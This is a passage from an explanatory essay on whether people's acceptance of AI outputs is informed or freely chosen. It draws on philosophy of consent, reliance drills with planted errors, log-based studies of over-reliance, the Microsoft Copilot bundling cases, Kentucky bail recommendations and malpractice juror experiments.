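The comparison has limits. A patient is deciding about her own body and may choose to stay ignorant. A lawyer or a nurse who accepts an AI's answer is often deciding for someone else, who has not agreed to that ignorance. So the standard of understanding carries over, but the right to waive it often does not. (Whether a click counts as consent in law is a separate question.)

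An acceptance is uninformed if the person does not understand what they are accepting, whoever is to blame for that. A patient who ignores a clear explanation is therefore still uninformed. Some philosophers think her consent is valid anyway because she had a fair opportunity to understand, which is a reasonable view of whether the doctor has wronged her.

### Correct but uninformed, informed but wrong

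Whether an acceptance was informed and whether the output was correct are separate questions, so there are four combinations.

| | Output correct | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Informed** | An accountant asks an AI which tax rule applies, reads the rule and agrees. | A gardener reads a forecast of a mild night, knows that such forecasts miss a frost one night in ten, and leaves her plants out. There is a frost. |
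| **Uninformed** | A student hands in a valid proof that she cannot follow. | Schwartz files a brief with invented cases. |

The gardener made no mistake if covering the plants every night would be worse for her than losing them now and then. The student did well by luck, or at least because of the chatbot's work rather than her own. If she does the same next week and the proof is invalid, she will hand that in too.

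An experiment that counts accepted errors would identify Schwartz and the gardener but not the student. A test of understanding would identify the student, as well as Schwartz.

### A calculator, a doctor and a block of code

A shop assistant uses a calculator to work out 17% of £348 and gets £59.16. She doesn't know how the chip does it, but she knows what a percentage is and that calculators are hardly ever wrong, and she would notice if the display showed £591.60. Her acceptance is informed because she doesn't need to understand the circuit for what she is doing. Ibrahim and colleagues treat calculators as a less worrying case for similar reasons. The tool is highly reliable, the skill it replaces is narrow, and errors usually do little harm. LLMs are not yet that reliable across the range of things people ask them.

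A patient who agrees to a heart operation because her doctor recommends it, and asks him to spare her the details, is harder to classify. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient can autonomously authorise her doctor to make all her treatment decisions. In the textbook chapter *Respect for Autonomy*, Beauchamp and Childress distinguish this from authorising the procedure itself. A patient who signs a consent form without reading it may have authorised the physician to proceed, but she has not autonomously authorised the procedure, because she lacks material information about it.

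The patient's decision to leave the matter to the doctor may well be informed, if she has good grounds for trusting him and knows roughly what she is handing over. But her acceptance of this particular operation is uninformed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that consent can remain valid when patients know that they understand poorly and go ahead anyway. Such patients are much like people who defer knowingly, whereas someone who wrongly believes that she understands has not decided to defer.

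Suppose a programmer merges LLM-written code that passes its tests, though she can't explain how it works. The tests do verify the code, but only on the inputs someone thought to try. That is enough for a script that renames some files once, with a backup. If the code handles payments, she also needs to know what it does with untested inputs and whether it opens a security hole, and she needs to understand it well enough to repair it when it breaks. Accepting it without that knowledge is uninformed, even if the code never fails.

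The same gap in knowledge can therefore be harmless in one use and serious in another, so the definition is harder to apply than a rule that people must be able to explain what they accept. But the shop assistant and nearly everyone else would break that rule.

### Hardwig's argument for trusting experts

The philosopher John Hardwig gave the best-known defence of accepting what one cannot check, in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). His argument runs roughly as follows:

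1. People believe many things for which they don't have the evidence themselves, such as that smoking causes lung cancer.
2. An expert has carried out the inquiry and has good reasons for the belief.
3. The layperson has good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons.
4. Good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons are themselves good reasons to believe, even though they are not evidence for the claim itself.
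5. The layperson lacks the time, the training and perhaps the ability to repeat the inquiry, so her own attempt would probably lead to a worse-founded belief.

It can therefore be rational to defer and irrational to insist on thinking for oneself. Hardwig applied this to experts as well as laypeople, citing a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. If knowing the result required one person to hold all the evidence, nobody would have known it.

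In the case of AI, critics usually accept most of this argument but dispute the third premise. Laypeople have reasons to trust human experts even when they can't follow the science. A surgeon has a training record, colleagues who would object to a reckless plan, and a licence she can lose. A chatbot faces no comparable penalty, and in *Mata* the court fined the lawyers and their firm.

The reply is right about accountability but less convincing about track records. Researchers have tested some AI systems on thousands of cases, while few patients could find out how often their family doctor is wrong. A person who knows an AI's measured error rate on cases like the one she faces has much the same kind of reason to defer that Hardwig described. A good average on other kinds of question doesn't give her that reason, and neither does a confident tone, although people can easily mistake it for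 expertise in conversation.

Under Hardwig's argument, people can therefore accept an answer without understanding why it is true, but they still need to know how reliable its source is, because the third premise fails without that knowledge.

### Feeling that one understands

Someone who defers knowingly can at least look for help when the stakes rise. That is less likely if she thinks she already understands. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil devised a test for this mistake in 2002:

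1. Participants rate how well they understand how an everyday device works, such as a zip, a flush toilet or a cylinder lock.
2. They write out a step-by-step explanation of how it works.
3. They rate their understanding again.

The ratings typically fell once people had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. The drop was much smaller for other kinds of knowledge, such as film plots, which suggests that people are not equally overconfident about everything. They may confuse being able to recognise or use a device with being able to explain it.

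A researcher could run the same test on a chatbot's explanation of something like a pension rule. A large fall would show that the person had overestimated her understanding. The size of the fall doesn't measure how much she understands, because someone who knows nothing and says so will show no fall.

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett applied this idea to scientists who use AI. They warn that researchers may overestimate how deeply they understand a phenomenon because an AI tool predicts it well. Researchers may also believe they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tool, and they may think the tool is neutral when it reflects its data and its makers. The paper makes an argument and reports no experiment, so it doesn't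 show how common these illusions are. It suggests that expertise in a field offers limited protection, and that asking people whether they understood an output is a poor way to measure whether they did.

### Asking people to explain

Doctors and nurses use a method called teach-back to check whether a patient has understood. It adapts easily to an AI's output:

1. Someone who knows the subject lists the material points before the session.
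2. The person reads the output and then puts it away.
3. She explains it in her own words, including what she will do next.
4. The listener marks which points she got right.
5. The listener explains the missing points, and she tries again.

For research, only the first attempt at an explanation counts, because later attempts measure how well the listener taught. Comprehension questions also test understanding and can be given to more people, but they are less likely to reveal a misunderstanding that nobody expected.

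Good questions require people to use the information. The tenant from the previous section might repeat "two months' notice" from the chatbot's summary of her lease without knowing what to do with it. A better test is to ask her when she must write to the landlord to leave on 30 June. It also helps to ask about known mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many volunteers in medical trials don't understand that they may not receive the treatment under study, or that the trial's purpose is to advance science and not necessarily to benefit them. A tester might ask chatbot users whether the system looked up a citation or composed it.

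These methods cannot show that the output is right. The tenant could clearly explain the wrong notice period and answer every question as the summary does. The methods also cannot show that she accepted the answer because of what she understood.

Someone must also set the pass mark for a test of understanding. In 2019 Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt had a panel of experts agree on the facts a person must understand before donating samples to a biobank. When the experts learned that a third of potential participants still didn't understand all of these facts after review and retesting, many became unsure what to require. They may have been sensibly correcting a standard that was too strict, or they may have been adjusting it to what people could pass.

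### Predicting when the system will fail

Teach-back says little about whether someone understands the source. To test that, a researcher can ask her to predict its mistakes:

1. The researcher collects questions of the kind she actually asks, and finds out which ones the system gets wrong.
2. She sees the questions but not the system's answers.
3. She marks the ones she expects it to get wrong.
4. The researcher compares her marks with the real errors and with what guessing would achieve.

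Suppose a chatbot gets 8 of 40 questions wrong. One user marks 10 questions as likely errors, and 6 of them are among the 8 it got wrong. Marking 10 at random would catch only 2 on average, so she has some idea of where the system is weak. Another user correctly says that the chatbot is wrong about 20% of the time, but her 10 marks catch only 2 errors. She knows the overall error rate but can't tell where to be careful. Lee and See would say her trust has good calibration but poor resolution.

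The test hides the answers because a user who knows the subject could otherwise spot the errors without knowing anything about the system. Even so, a user's good score may reflect a simple rule of thumb, such as that chatbots do badly on obscure topics. For most purposes that's fine, since she can use the rule to decide when to check. But the result does go out of date. A company may update its model and change which questions it gets wrong, so that even an experienced user's expectations are no longer accurate.

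### Planted errors and reliance drills

Testers can plant an error to see whether a person notices it while working. They change a correct output, present it in the usual way and record whether the person accepts it. The error can be in a conclusion, a citation or one step of the reasoning. An error in the reasoning is the most informative about understanding, because a person who checks only whether the conclusion sounds right will miss it. In a coding tool, a tester could plant a harmful command.

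Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose that organisations routinely test their own staff by planting errors in the AI outputs they use. They compare this to the fake scam emails that companies send to employees to see who clicks. In their example, a doctor alters an LLM's diagnoses to see whether medical students report the mistakes. To show that the errors could be produced automatically, they instructed the model GPT-4o mini to mislead the user on an exam question about a patient's heart sounds. It named the wrong heart defect and gave a plausible reason. Without the instruction, it typically answered correctly.

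A drill has five steps. The organisation decides what kind of error to plant, assesses the risk, runs the drill, checks that nobody came to harm, and then helps the people who failed, first with a warning and then with a training course if necessary. An unannounced drill during normal work gives the most realistic result but may show a doctor a false diagnosis during an emergency. Hunter and colleagues suggest that managers time drills to avoid emergencies or let some doctors suspend them. They rule out live drills for nuclear command.

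They define over-reliance as trying to follow AI advice on a problem that one would solve more effectively alone. A drill does not quite measure this, because a student who doesn't notice that the heart defect is wrong may have deferred to the LLM or may not know the right answer. The tester needs to see how she does on similar questions without the LLM, just as calculating RAIR and RSR requires an answer given before the AI's advice.

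Another weakness is that a student who rejects everything will pass, so the tester should also count how often she rejects unaltered outputs. Hunter and colleagues warn that people may overcorrect after a drill, and recommend a debriefing to explain its purpose. They add that drills may make staff anxious or drive them to AI tools that the organisation does not monitor.

Small numbers make the results unreliable. In the medical example, students pass only if they report every mistake. A careful student who catches 80% of errors will pass a drill with one planted error 80% of the time, but a drill with five only 33% of the time. A careless student who catches 30% of errors will still pass the one-error drill 30% of the time. An organisation could reasonably use a few drills to estimate a whole department's performance, but it should be slow to judge an individual on a single drill.

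Hunter and colleagues propose drills and acknowledge that organisations may want evidence that the drills justify the investment. Until someone provides that evidence, the comparison with scam emails is mostly a reason to think drills are practical.

### Swapping what people chose

In a study published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed raised the figure to no more than about a quarter.

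Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness. Some people justified the swapped photograph by citing details that their real choice lacked, such as earrings. In a later experiment, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg secretly reversed two statements in a survey on moral questions after people had answered it. When they asked people to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements.

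To apply the method to AI, a tester could ask someone to choose between two recommendations from a chatbot, then show her the rejected one as her choice and ask why she preferred it. If she defends it without hesitation, the content of the recommendation probably had little influence on her preference. The tester must tell her about the swap afterwards and restore her real choice.

The result would be easy to misread, because people also miss swaps of choices they made without AI. The tester would therefore need a comparison group who chose between recommendations from a person. People may also fail to point out a swap because they forgot their choice or want to be polite to the experimenter. In other tests, a good explanation after the fact is weak evidence that someone understood the output when they accepted it, because people can give fluent and sincere reasons for a choice they did not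 make.

### What logs can and cannot reveal

All of these tests interrupt or deceive people. Software can instead record their normal behavior, such as whether they open a cited source, how long a reply stays on the screen and what they change in the reply before using it.

Logs are better evidence that someone did not understand an output than that she did. If a 1,200-word reply is on her screen for only 20 seconds before she pastes it into a report, she cannot have read it properly. If it is there for ten minutes, she may have studied it or been doing something else. A log of whether a lawyer opened a source is also ambiguous, because she may already know the case without opening it, or may open it and look only at the title.

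Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, combined logs with planted errors. They recruited 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22, and gave them three kinds of task with a 15-minute limit:

- **Survival quiz.** Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness on the moon or in a desert, once with an LLM and once without. The LLM gave a wrong ranking and invented reasons for it.
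- **Article summary.** Participants summarised a 700-word article about sneezing, with 11 planted errors in the LLM's version.
- **Trip planning.** Participants planned a visit to Copenhagen, with 20 planted errors such as false admission prices. They could search the web.

If a participant challenged an error, the LLM defended it. For the summary and the trip, the over-reliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's final text. For the quiz, the score was how much worse the participant's ranking was with the LLM than without it.

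A browser extension recorded scrolling, clicks, typing, copying, pasting and pauses of more than three seconds. After removing incomplete logs, Liu and colleagues had 62 for the quiz, 70 for the summary and 60 for the trip. They cut each log into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to sort similar stretches into 154 groups. They kept the 54 groups whose average over-reliance scores were replicated in separate test data, and 18 of those had clearly high or low scores. They described five patterns.

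| Behaviour | Task | High over-reliance | Low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | 5–6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs | 1–3 times a minute, sometimes with edits afterwards |
| Reading the task first | Summary and trip | Not found | Scrolled through the task page at the start |
| Returning to the LLM | Quiz | Went back for each ranking | Read the reply, then ranked the items alone |
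| Editing | Summary | Scrolled quickly and pasted long blocks | Made small changes at particular places |
| Pausing before a prompt | Quiz | Paused, asked a follow-up question, then accepted the answer | Not found |

The last pattern comes from only nine people, but it is the most relevant to uninformed acceptance. When these participants had doubts, they asked the same LLM again. One disagreed with its ranking, discussed the reasons with it and reported that "it convinced me". Schwartz did much the same when he asked ChatGPT to show him *Varghese*. A system that counted questions as a sign of critical thinking would have rated all of them careful users.

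The evidence for the other patterns is weaker than the table may suggest. None appeared in all three tasks. They were based on a small number of people, and for some patterns that number differs between the paper's summary and its text (32 or 36 for copying and pasting). Each stretch began one second after the previous one, so a single person contributed many nearly identical stretches. If the statistical tests treated these as separate observations, they would make chance differences look more reliable than they were.

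Participants also had a time limit and instructions to use the LLM, so they may have copied often to finish on time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and say they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance.

They still suggest that software could use the patterns as triggers, for example by highlighting names and numbers when someone pastes repeatedly. A false alarm would only briefly irritate the user. An employer who used the same logs to decide which staff were careless would need much better evidence, since someone who pastes a whole paragraph may have understood every word of it.

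## Accepting without a real choice, and how it is detected

An insurer's claims assessor reads a model's estimate that a patient needs 14 more days of nursing care. She thinks the patient needs 30 but enters 14 because her manager scores staff on how closely they follow the model. She understands the estimate, so a test of understanding would not show that she accepted it under pressure.

A person can lack a real choice in four ways. Someone may threaten her with a penalty for refusing. She may have no acceptable alternative, even without a threat. She may be counted as accepting by default, in a way that is hard to notice or undo. Or someone may manipulate her into accepting, such as by misleading her about her options. These can overlap, but they need different remedies, since removing a penalty doesn't help someone who can't find how to turn off a default.

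### Threats, offers and baselines

In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a threat makes the consequences of an action worse than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events, while an offer makes them better. An employer makes an offer by promising $500 to staff who use an AI tool, and a threat by saying it will dismiss those who don't.

The hard part is deciding what was expected. Suppose a firm has always paid a year-end bonus, though no contract requires it, and now pays it only to people who use AI. This is a threat compared with last year but an offer compared with the contract. Nozick saw that "expected" can mean either what is likely or what morality requires. His example was a slave whose owner beats him every day and proposes to skip a beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with what the slave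 can predict, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. Nozick thought the baseline here should be the course of events the slave would prefer.

In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer argued that a proposal is coercive only if it is wrongful and leaves the person no reasonable alternative but to agree. An employer may usually decide which tools staff use, so an order to draft letters with a chatbot is not normally coercive under this test, even for an employee who can't afford to lose her job. An order to certify that she has checked letters she had no time to read is wrongful, and it is coercive if she has no reasonable alternative. Acceptance without real choice is broader than coercion in Wertheimer's sense, because it includes accepting something to avoid penalties that the employer is entitled to impose.

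Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said on a podcast in August 2025 that he had told engineers to sign up for AI coding tools within a week, then met those who had not and fired some who had no good reason. The dismissals are more than an allegation because Armstrong described them himself, but his account gives only the company's side. The threat concerned using the tools, so an engineer could have complied by signing up and rejecting every suggested line. A mandate to use AI compels people to accept its outputs only when combined with another pressure, such as a deadline that leaves no time to write the code by hand.

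### Options worth having

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that people can lack autonomy even if nobody threatens them, because autonomy also requires an adequate range of options. He imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food, who can decide when to eat and sleep but nothing more important. He also imagined a woman hunted by a fierce animal on a small island, whose every decision is about staying alive.

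The claims assessor may decide how to word her notes and which file to open first. These choices are as trivial as those of the man in the pit if the consequences of departing from the model's estimate would be more than she could bear. That depends largely on how she is scored. She has an adequate alternative if the score is a small part of her annual review and her manager accepts a good explanation, but not if three departures in a month would lose her the job and every other insurer nearby scores staff in the same way.

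One objection to a demanding view of adequate options is that it would make nearly all work unfree, since most people work because they need the money. It helps to consider only the option to reject a particular output, and to compare what the worker would lose by rejecting it with what is at stake. Many people would expect a professional to give up a small bonus to prevent a patient's early discharge, but not to give up her livelihood.

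### Defaults and manipulation

A woman types a question into a search engine and sees an AI summary above the links, which she did not request. Nobody has threatened her, and she can scroll past it in a second. She had no choice about seeing the summary, but she has a real choice about accepting it, provided she can tell what it is and the links are easy to reach. (Whether advice that appears automatically has more influence than advice people ask for is a question for experiments.)

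A default is what happens if a person does nothing. Defaults save effort and often suit the people they affect. But they undermine choice when people don't know about them or can't undo them with reasonable effort.

Raz distinguished coercion, which reduces a person's options, from manipulation, which distorts how she chooses among them. A tool would manipulate a nurse if it told her that most of her colleagues accept a suggestion when nobody had counted. A hidden default is manipulative only if someone hid it to change what people chose, but one hidden by oversight leaves them with just as little choice.

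### The cheaper plan behind the cancel button

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft on 27 October 2025 over Copilot, the AI assistant it had added to its Microsoft 365 home subscriptions. Microsoft told subscribers on automatic renewal that their plans would include Copilot and cost more, with a Personal plan rising from A$109 to A$159 a year. The regulator alleges that two emails and a blog post gave about 2.7 million customers the false impression that they had to pay more or cancel (ACCC, *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*).

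Microsoft also offered a third option, a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price. To reach it, subscribers had to open the subscriptions section of their account, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft deliberately concealed the plan to keep more people on the more expensive one. It also argues that cancelling was a poor alternative because many people depend on the Office apps and have few substitutes.

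If the allegations are true, customers could undo the default only by finding an option Microsoft had hidden, and hiding it deliberately would also be manipulation. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds (iTnews, *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*). The case was still before the court at the end of July 2026 (Windows Latest, *Microsoft could lose 10% of global revenue over Copilot price hike*, 2026).

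Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) announced its own investigation on 29 July 2026 and has not yet concluded whether Microsoft broke the law. Microsoft gave British customers the new features at no extra cost until their subscriptions ended, then moved them to a plan that cost £25 a year more unless they acted. Italy's competition authority is also investigating whether customers had enough information and whether Microsoft's conduct was an "aggressive practice", a term in EU consumer law that covers harassment, coercion and undue influence.

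These cases concern acceptance of a product. A subscriber may have paid for Copilot without accepting any of its output. Bundling affects reliance indirectly, by giving an assistant to people who did not ask for one.

### When a recommendation takes the blame

People who disagree with an output may also accept it because they expect less blame if it is wrong. Some of the best evidence comes from bail decisions in Kentucky. After an arrest there, a court officer phones a judge, who decides within minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. In 2011 the officer could tell the judge whether a scoring checklist rated the defendant low, moderate or high risk. That June, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate risk. The scoring stayed the same, and judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

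*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used about 131,000 cases to estimate how the recommendation changed bail decisions. It compared low-risk and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, for which the law provided no recommendation. In the low-risk and moderate-risk cases, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a starting rate of 31%.

Some of that rise could have come from the score itself, because the law also required officers to mention it, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already used the score in about 80% of cases and adjusted for the rest. She concluded that the recommendation alone raised release without money bail by 30–40%, in relative terms, for defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Before the adjustment, she had estimated a rise of 6.2 percentage points from a low base of 16%.

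Her explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges expected. In a simplified version of her model, a judge compares two costs to herself:

cost of release = chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct after release

cost of money bail = chance that the defendant stays in jail × cost to the judge of jailing him

Suppose the chance of misconduct is 10% and the judge would receive 100 units of blame for it. The expected penalty to her for releasing the defendant is then 10 units. If money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, and that outcome carries a penalty to her of 16 units, the expected penalty for setting bail is 8, so she sets it. If a recommendation to release reduces the blame to 70 units, the expected penalty for release falls to 7, and she releases the defendant even though her opinion of the defendant has not changed.

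Albright did not measure blame or ask the judges about it. Her results count against the idea that recommendations matter only because they convey information about risk, since the score was the same before and after. Even in misdemeanour cases with no risk factors, where judges learned almost nothing new from the score, release without money bail rose by about 15 points. But judges may also have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature's view, or because it was easier than giving a reason.

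The judges were free to reject the recommendations. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* found that the median Kentucky judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. The share of these defendants released before trial, including those who posted money bail, rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

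The recommendation may even have given judges more freedom. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that only lenient mistakes are visible, because nobody can learn whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well if released. A judge who favoured release but feared bad publicity had a reason to be harsh, and a recommendation to release gave her some protection. A harsh output makes leniency harder to choose. Albright quotes a school therapist on how difficult it is to depart from an algorithm's high-risk rating: "you're just going to let them go?"

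### What jurors hold against a doctor

Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025) were also wary of the legal risk if their judgement differed from an AI's recommendation.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested whether doctors have reason to worry about how potential jurors would judge their use of AI advice. American adults each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a non-standard 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. Of the 2,060 people who finished,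 Tobia and colleagues excluded 704, nearly all for failing comprehension checks, but the results were similar with everyone included.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

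| Dose given | AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Non-standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(Tacconelli and colleagues print the 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint on a seven-point scale.)

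Among doctors who gave the same dose, agreeing with the AI added 1.22 points in 2020, whichever dose it was, and 0.42 points in the later American sample. In Germany, agreement made a clear difference for only one dose in each group, the standard dose among the public and the non-standard dose among physicians. The advantage of agreeing with the AI is therefore smaller in the newer samples, although the wording of the question also changed slightly.

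Such an advantage could lead a doctor to accept advice she thinks is worse for the patient. Suppose she believes the AI's dose has a 10% chance of causing harm and her own has a 6% chance. If a harmed patient would win in court 30% of the time when the doctor followed the AI and 60% of the time when she did not, her risk of losing a case is 3% with the AI's dose and 3.6% with her own, so the AI's dose lowers her legal risk even though it is more dangerous for the patient. If the patient's chances of winning were closer, say 40% and 50%, her own dose would be safer for both of them.

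Those percentages are invented, and participants rated reasonableness rather than reaching a verdict. They heard no competing experts, and neither experiment measured whether doctors change their treatment because of how they expect jurors to judge it.

The way a doctor works with the AI may also affect how jurors judge the doctor's errors. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment by researchers at Penn State, Brown and Seton Hall, in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who had misread a scan. Nearly 75% thought he had failed in his duty of care when he read the scan once, after seeing the AI's alert, compared with 53% when he had also read it beforehand.

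Information about the AI's errors can also reduce blame on the radiologist. In earlier work by the Brown researcher Michael Bernstein, reported by Medicine@Brown (2025), half of the mock jurors sided with the patient when both the radiologist and the AI had missed a brain bleed. The share fell to a third when jurors learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) cites a report that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. The review supports asking clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation. Such a record could protect a doctor who disagrees for good reasons, but if she has to write a note only when she rejects the advice, disagreeing becomes more work.

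### Why the acceptance rate is not enough

Suppose two offices each process 1,000 claims with the same model, and staff in both accept 95% of its outputs. In the first office, staff disagree with 50 outputs and override all 50. In the second, they disagree with 200 but override only 50, because their manager counts overrides against them. The acceptance rate is the same, but staff in the second office accept 150 outputs they believe are wrong.

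A high acceptance rate may mean that the model is good or that people are not checking. Some people may be accepting outputs under pressure even when the rate is low, so a low rate does not prove that they are free to refuse. Differences between people under the same rules are more informative. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Many judges were evidently able to refuse, but refusing may have been harder for some than for others.

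### Comparing private and recorded answers

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants agreed with the actors about a third of the time. They agreed much less often when they could write their answers privately, which suggests that many had publicly given answers they did not believe.

Researchers can use the same comparison to detect compelled acceptance of AI outputs:

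1. Staff see the case and the model's output, and record a decision as usual.
2. A researcher outside the firm asks for their private opinion on a random sample of the same cases, and guarantees that the employer will not see it.
3. The researcher counts the cases in which someone recorded the model's answer but privately thought it wrong.

This private answer has to come after the person has seen the output. In a judge-advisor task, the first answer comes before the advice, so a later change could mean that the advice honestly persuaded the person.

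Even so, a mismatch may not be due to pressure. The assessor might think 30 days is right but enter 14 because she knows the model is usually more accurate than she is. The researcher should therefore also ask what she would enter if nobody scored her. If she would still enter 14, she is deferring to the model. If she would enter 30, the scoring probably changed her decision.

### Changing the default or the cost of refusing

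A firm can use an experiment to measure the effect of pressure on its assessors without asking them about it. It could randomly choose half of them and stop counting their overrides against them for two months. If their override rate rises from 5% to 12% while the other group's stays at 5%, the penalty was preventing about seven overrides in every 100 cases. The firm should also check how many of the extra overrides were right, because a penalty can discourage careless overrides as well as justified ones. If the rate doesn't change, the assessors may agree with the model, or they may not believe the penalty has gone.

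Experiments can also test whether a little extra effort discourages people from overriding the AI. One group could override with a click while another has to write a paragraph. If the second group overrides less often, the writing might have put people off, or it might have made them reconsider. Asking people privately what they think can help separate the two, since those who reconsidered should privately agree with the answer they recorded.

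A company can measure the effect of a default by randomly deciding whether an AI feature starts on or off for each user. Suppose that a month later, the feature is on for 90% of users who started with it on, but only 30% of those who started with it off. The default then accounts for a difference of 60 percentage points. That doesn't show how many people want the feature, because inertia affects both groups. The company could give a third group the feature turned on, with a prominent switch to turn it off. If only 50% of them keep it, many in the first group probably kept it because they didn't notice the switch or couldn't find it.

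### Counting steps and asking staff

Researchers can also compare the steps needed to accept with the steps needed to refuse, without running an experiment on users. In the Microsoft case, accepting took no steps because the plan renewed automatically. Refusing the new plan while keeping the old features took only a few clicks, but the first was on a button for cancelling the subscription, so the number of clicks understates the difficulty. A better test is to ask people to keep their old plan at the old price, and record how many succeed and how long it takes. Outside software, the count of steps should include penalties, such as a meeting with a manager after each override.

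Anonymous surveys can reveal threats that never appear in a log. Useful questions are specific, such as whether the respondent entered an output last month that they believed was wrong, and what happened to the last colleague who refused to do so. But in a team of five, staff may reasonably doubt that their answers are anonymous.

A list experiment protects respondents better. Half the staff, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I have accepted an AI output I believed was wrong because refusing would have counted against me". If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, about 30% of staff have probably done so, and nobody has had to admit it. The method needs a large sample because answers to the harmless statements vary widely. It also misses anyone who has already resigned or been dismissed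 for refusing, so surveys of current staff may show the least evidence of pressure in workplaces where the penalties were harshest.

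## Why people accept answers they have not checked

People often accept wrong answers even when nobody is pressing them to and a check would take only a minute. They may want to save effort, shift their own answer towards the first one they see, or mistake fluent text for knowledge. They may also pay less attention after a run of correct outputs, misjudge what a system is good at, or assume that someone else will catch a mistake. These explanations often predict the same behaviour, so an experiment can show that people accept wrong answers without showing why.

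### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer, which people can catch if they stop to check it. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven such puzzles in three experiments with 1,372 participants. They preregistered the experiments, committing to their hypotheses in advance. Most participants could choose whether to use a chatbot, GPT-4o, while solving the puzzles. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way.

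Of the 359 participants in Study 1, 121 had no chatbot. The others consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The table shows the share of puzzles that people solved in this study and in Study 3, which tested rewards and feedback.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
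|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of on their own, and people without a chatbot got more than half the puzzles wrong.

The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot affected accuracy only when people consulted it, the whole drop came from the 52.8% of puzzles on which they did. In that case, accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 percentage points, so roughly a third of the wrong answers that people followed replaced a right one.

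People with the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77.0% compared with 65.3% for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who happened to get more wrong answers were not measurably less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. But they observed people's answers, not their thinking, so someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing counts the same as someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation.

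### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

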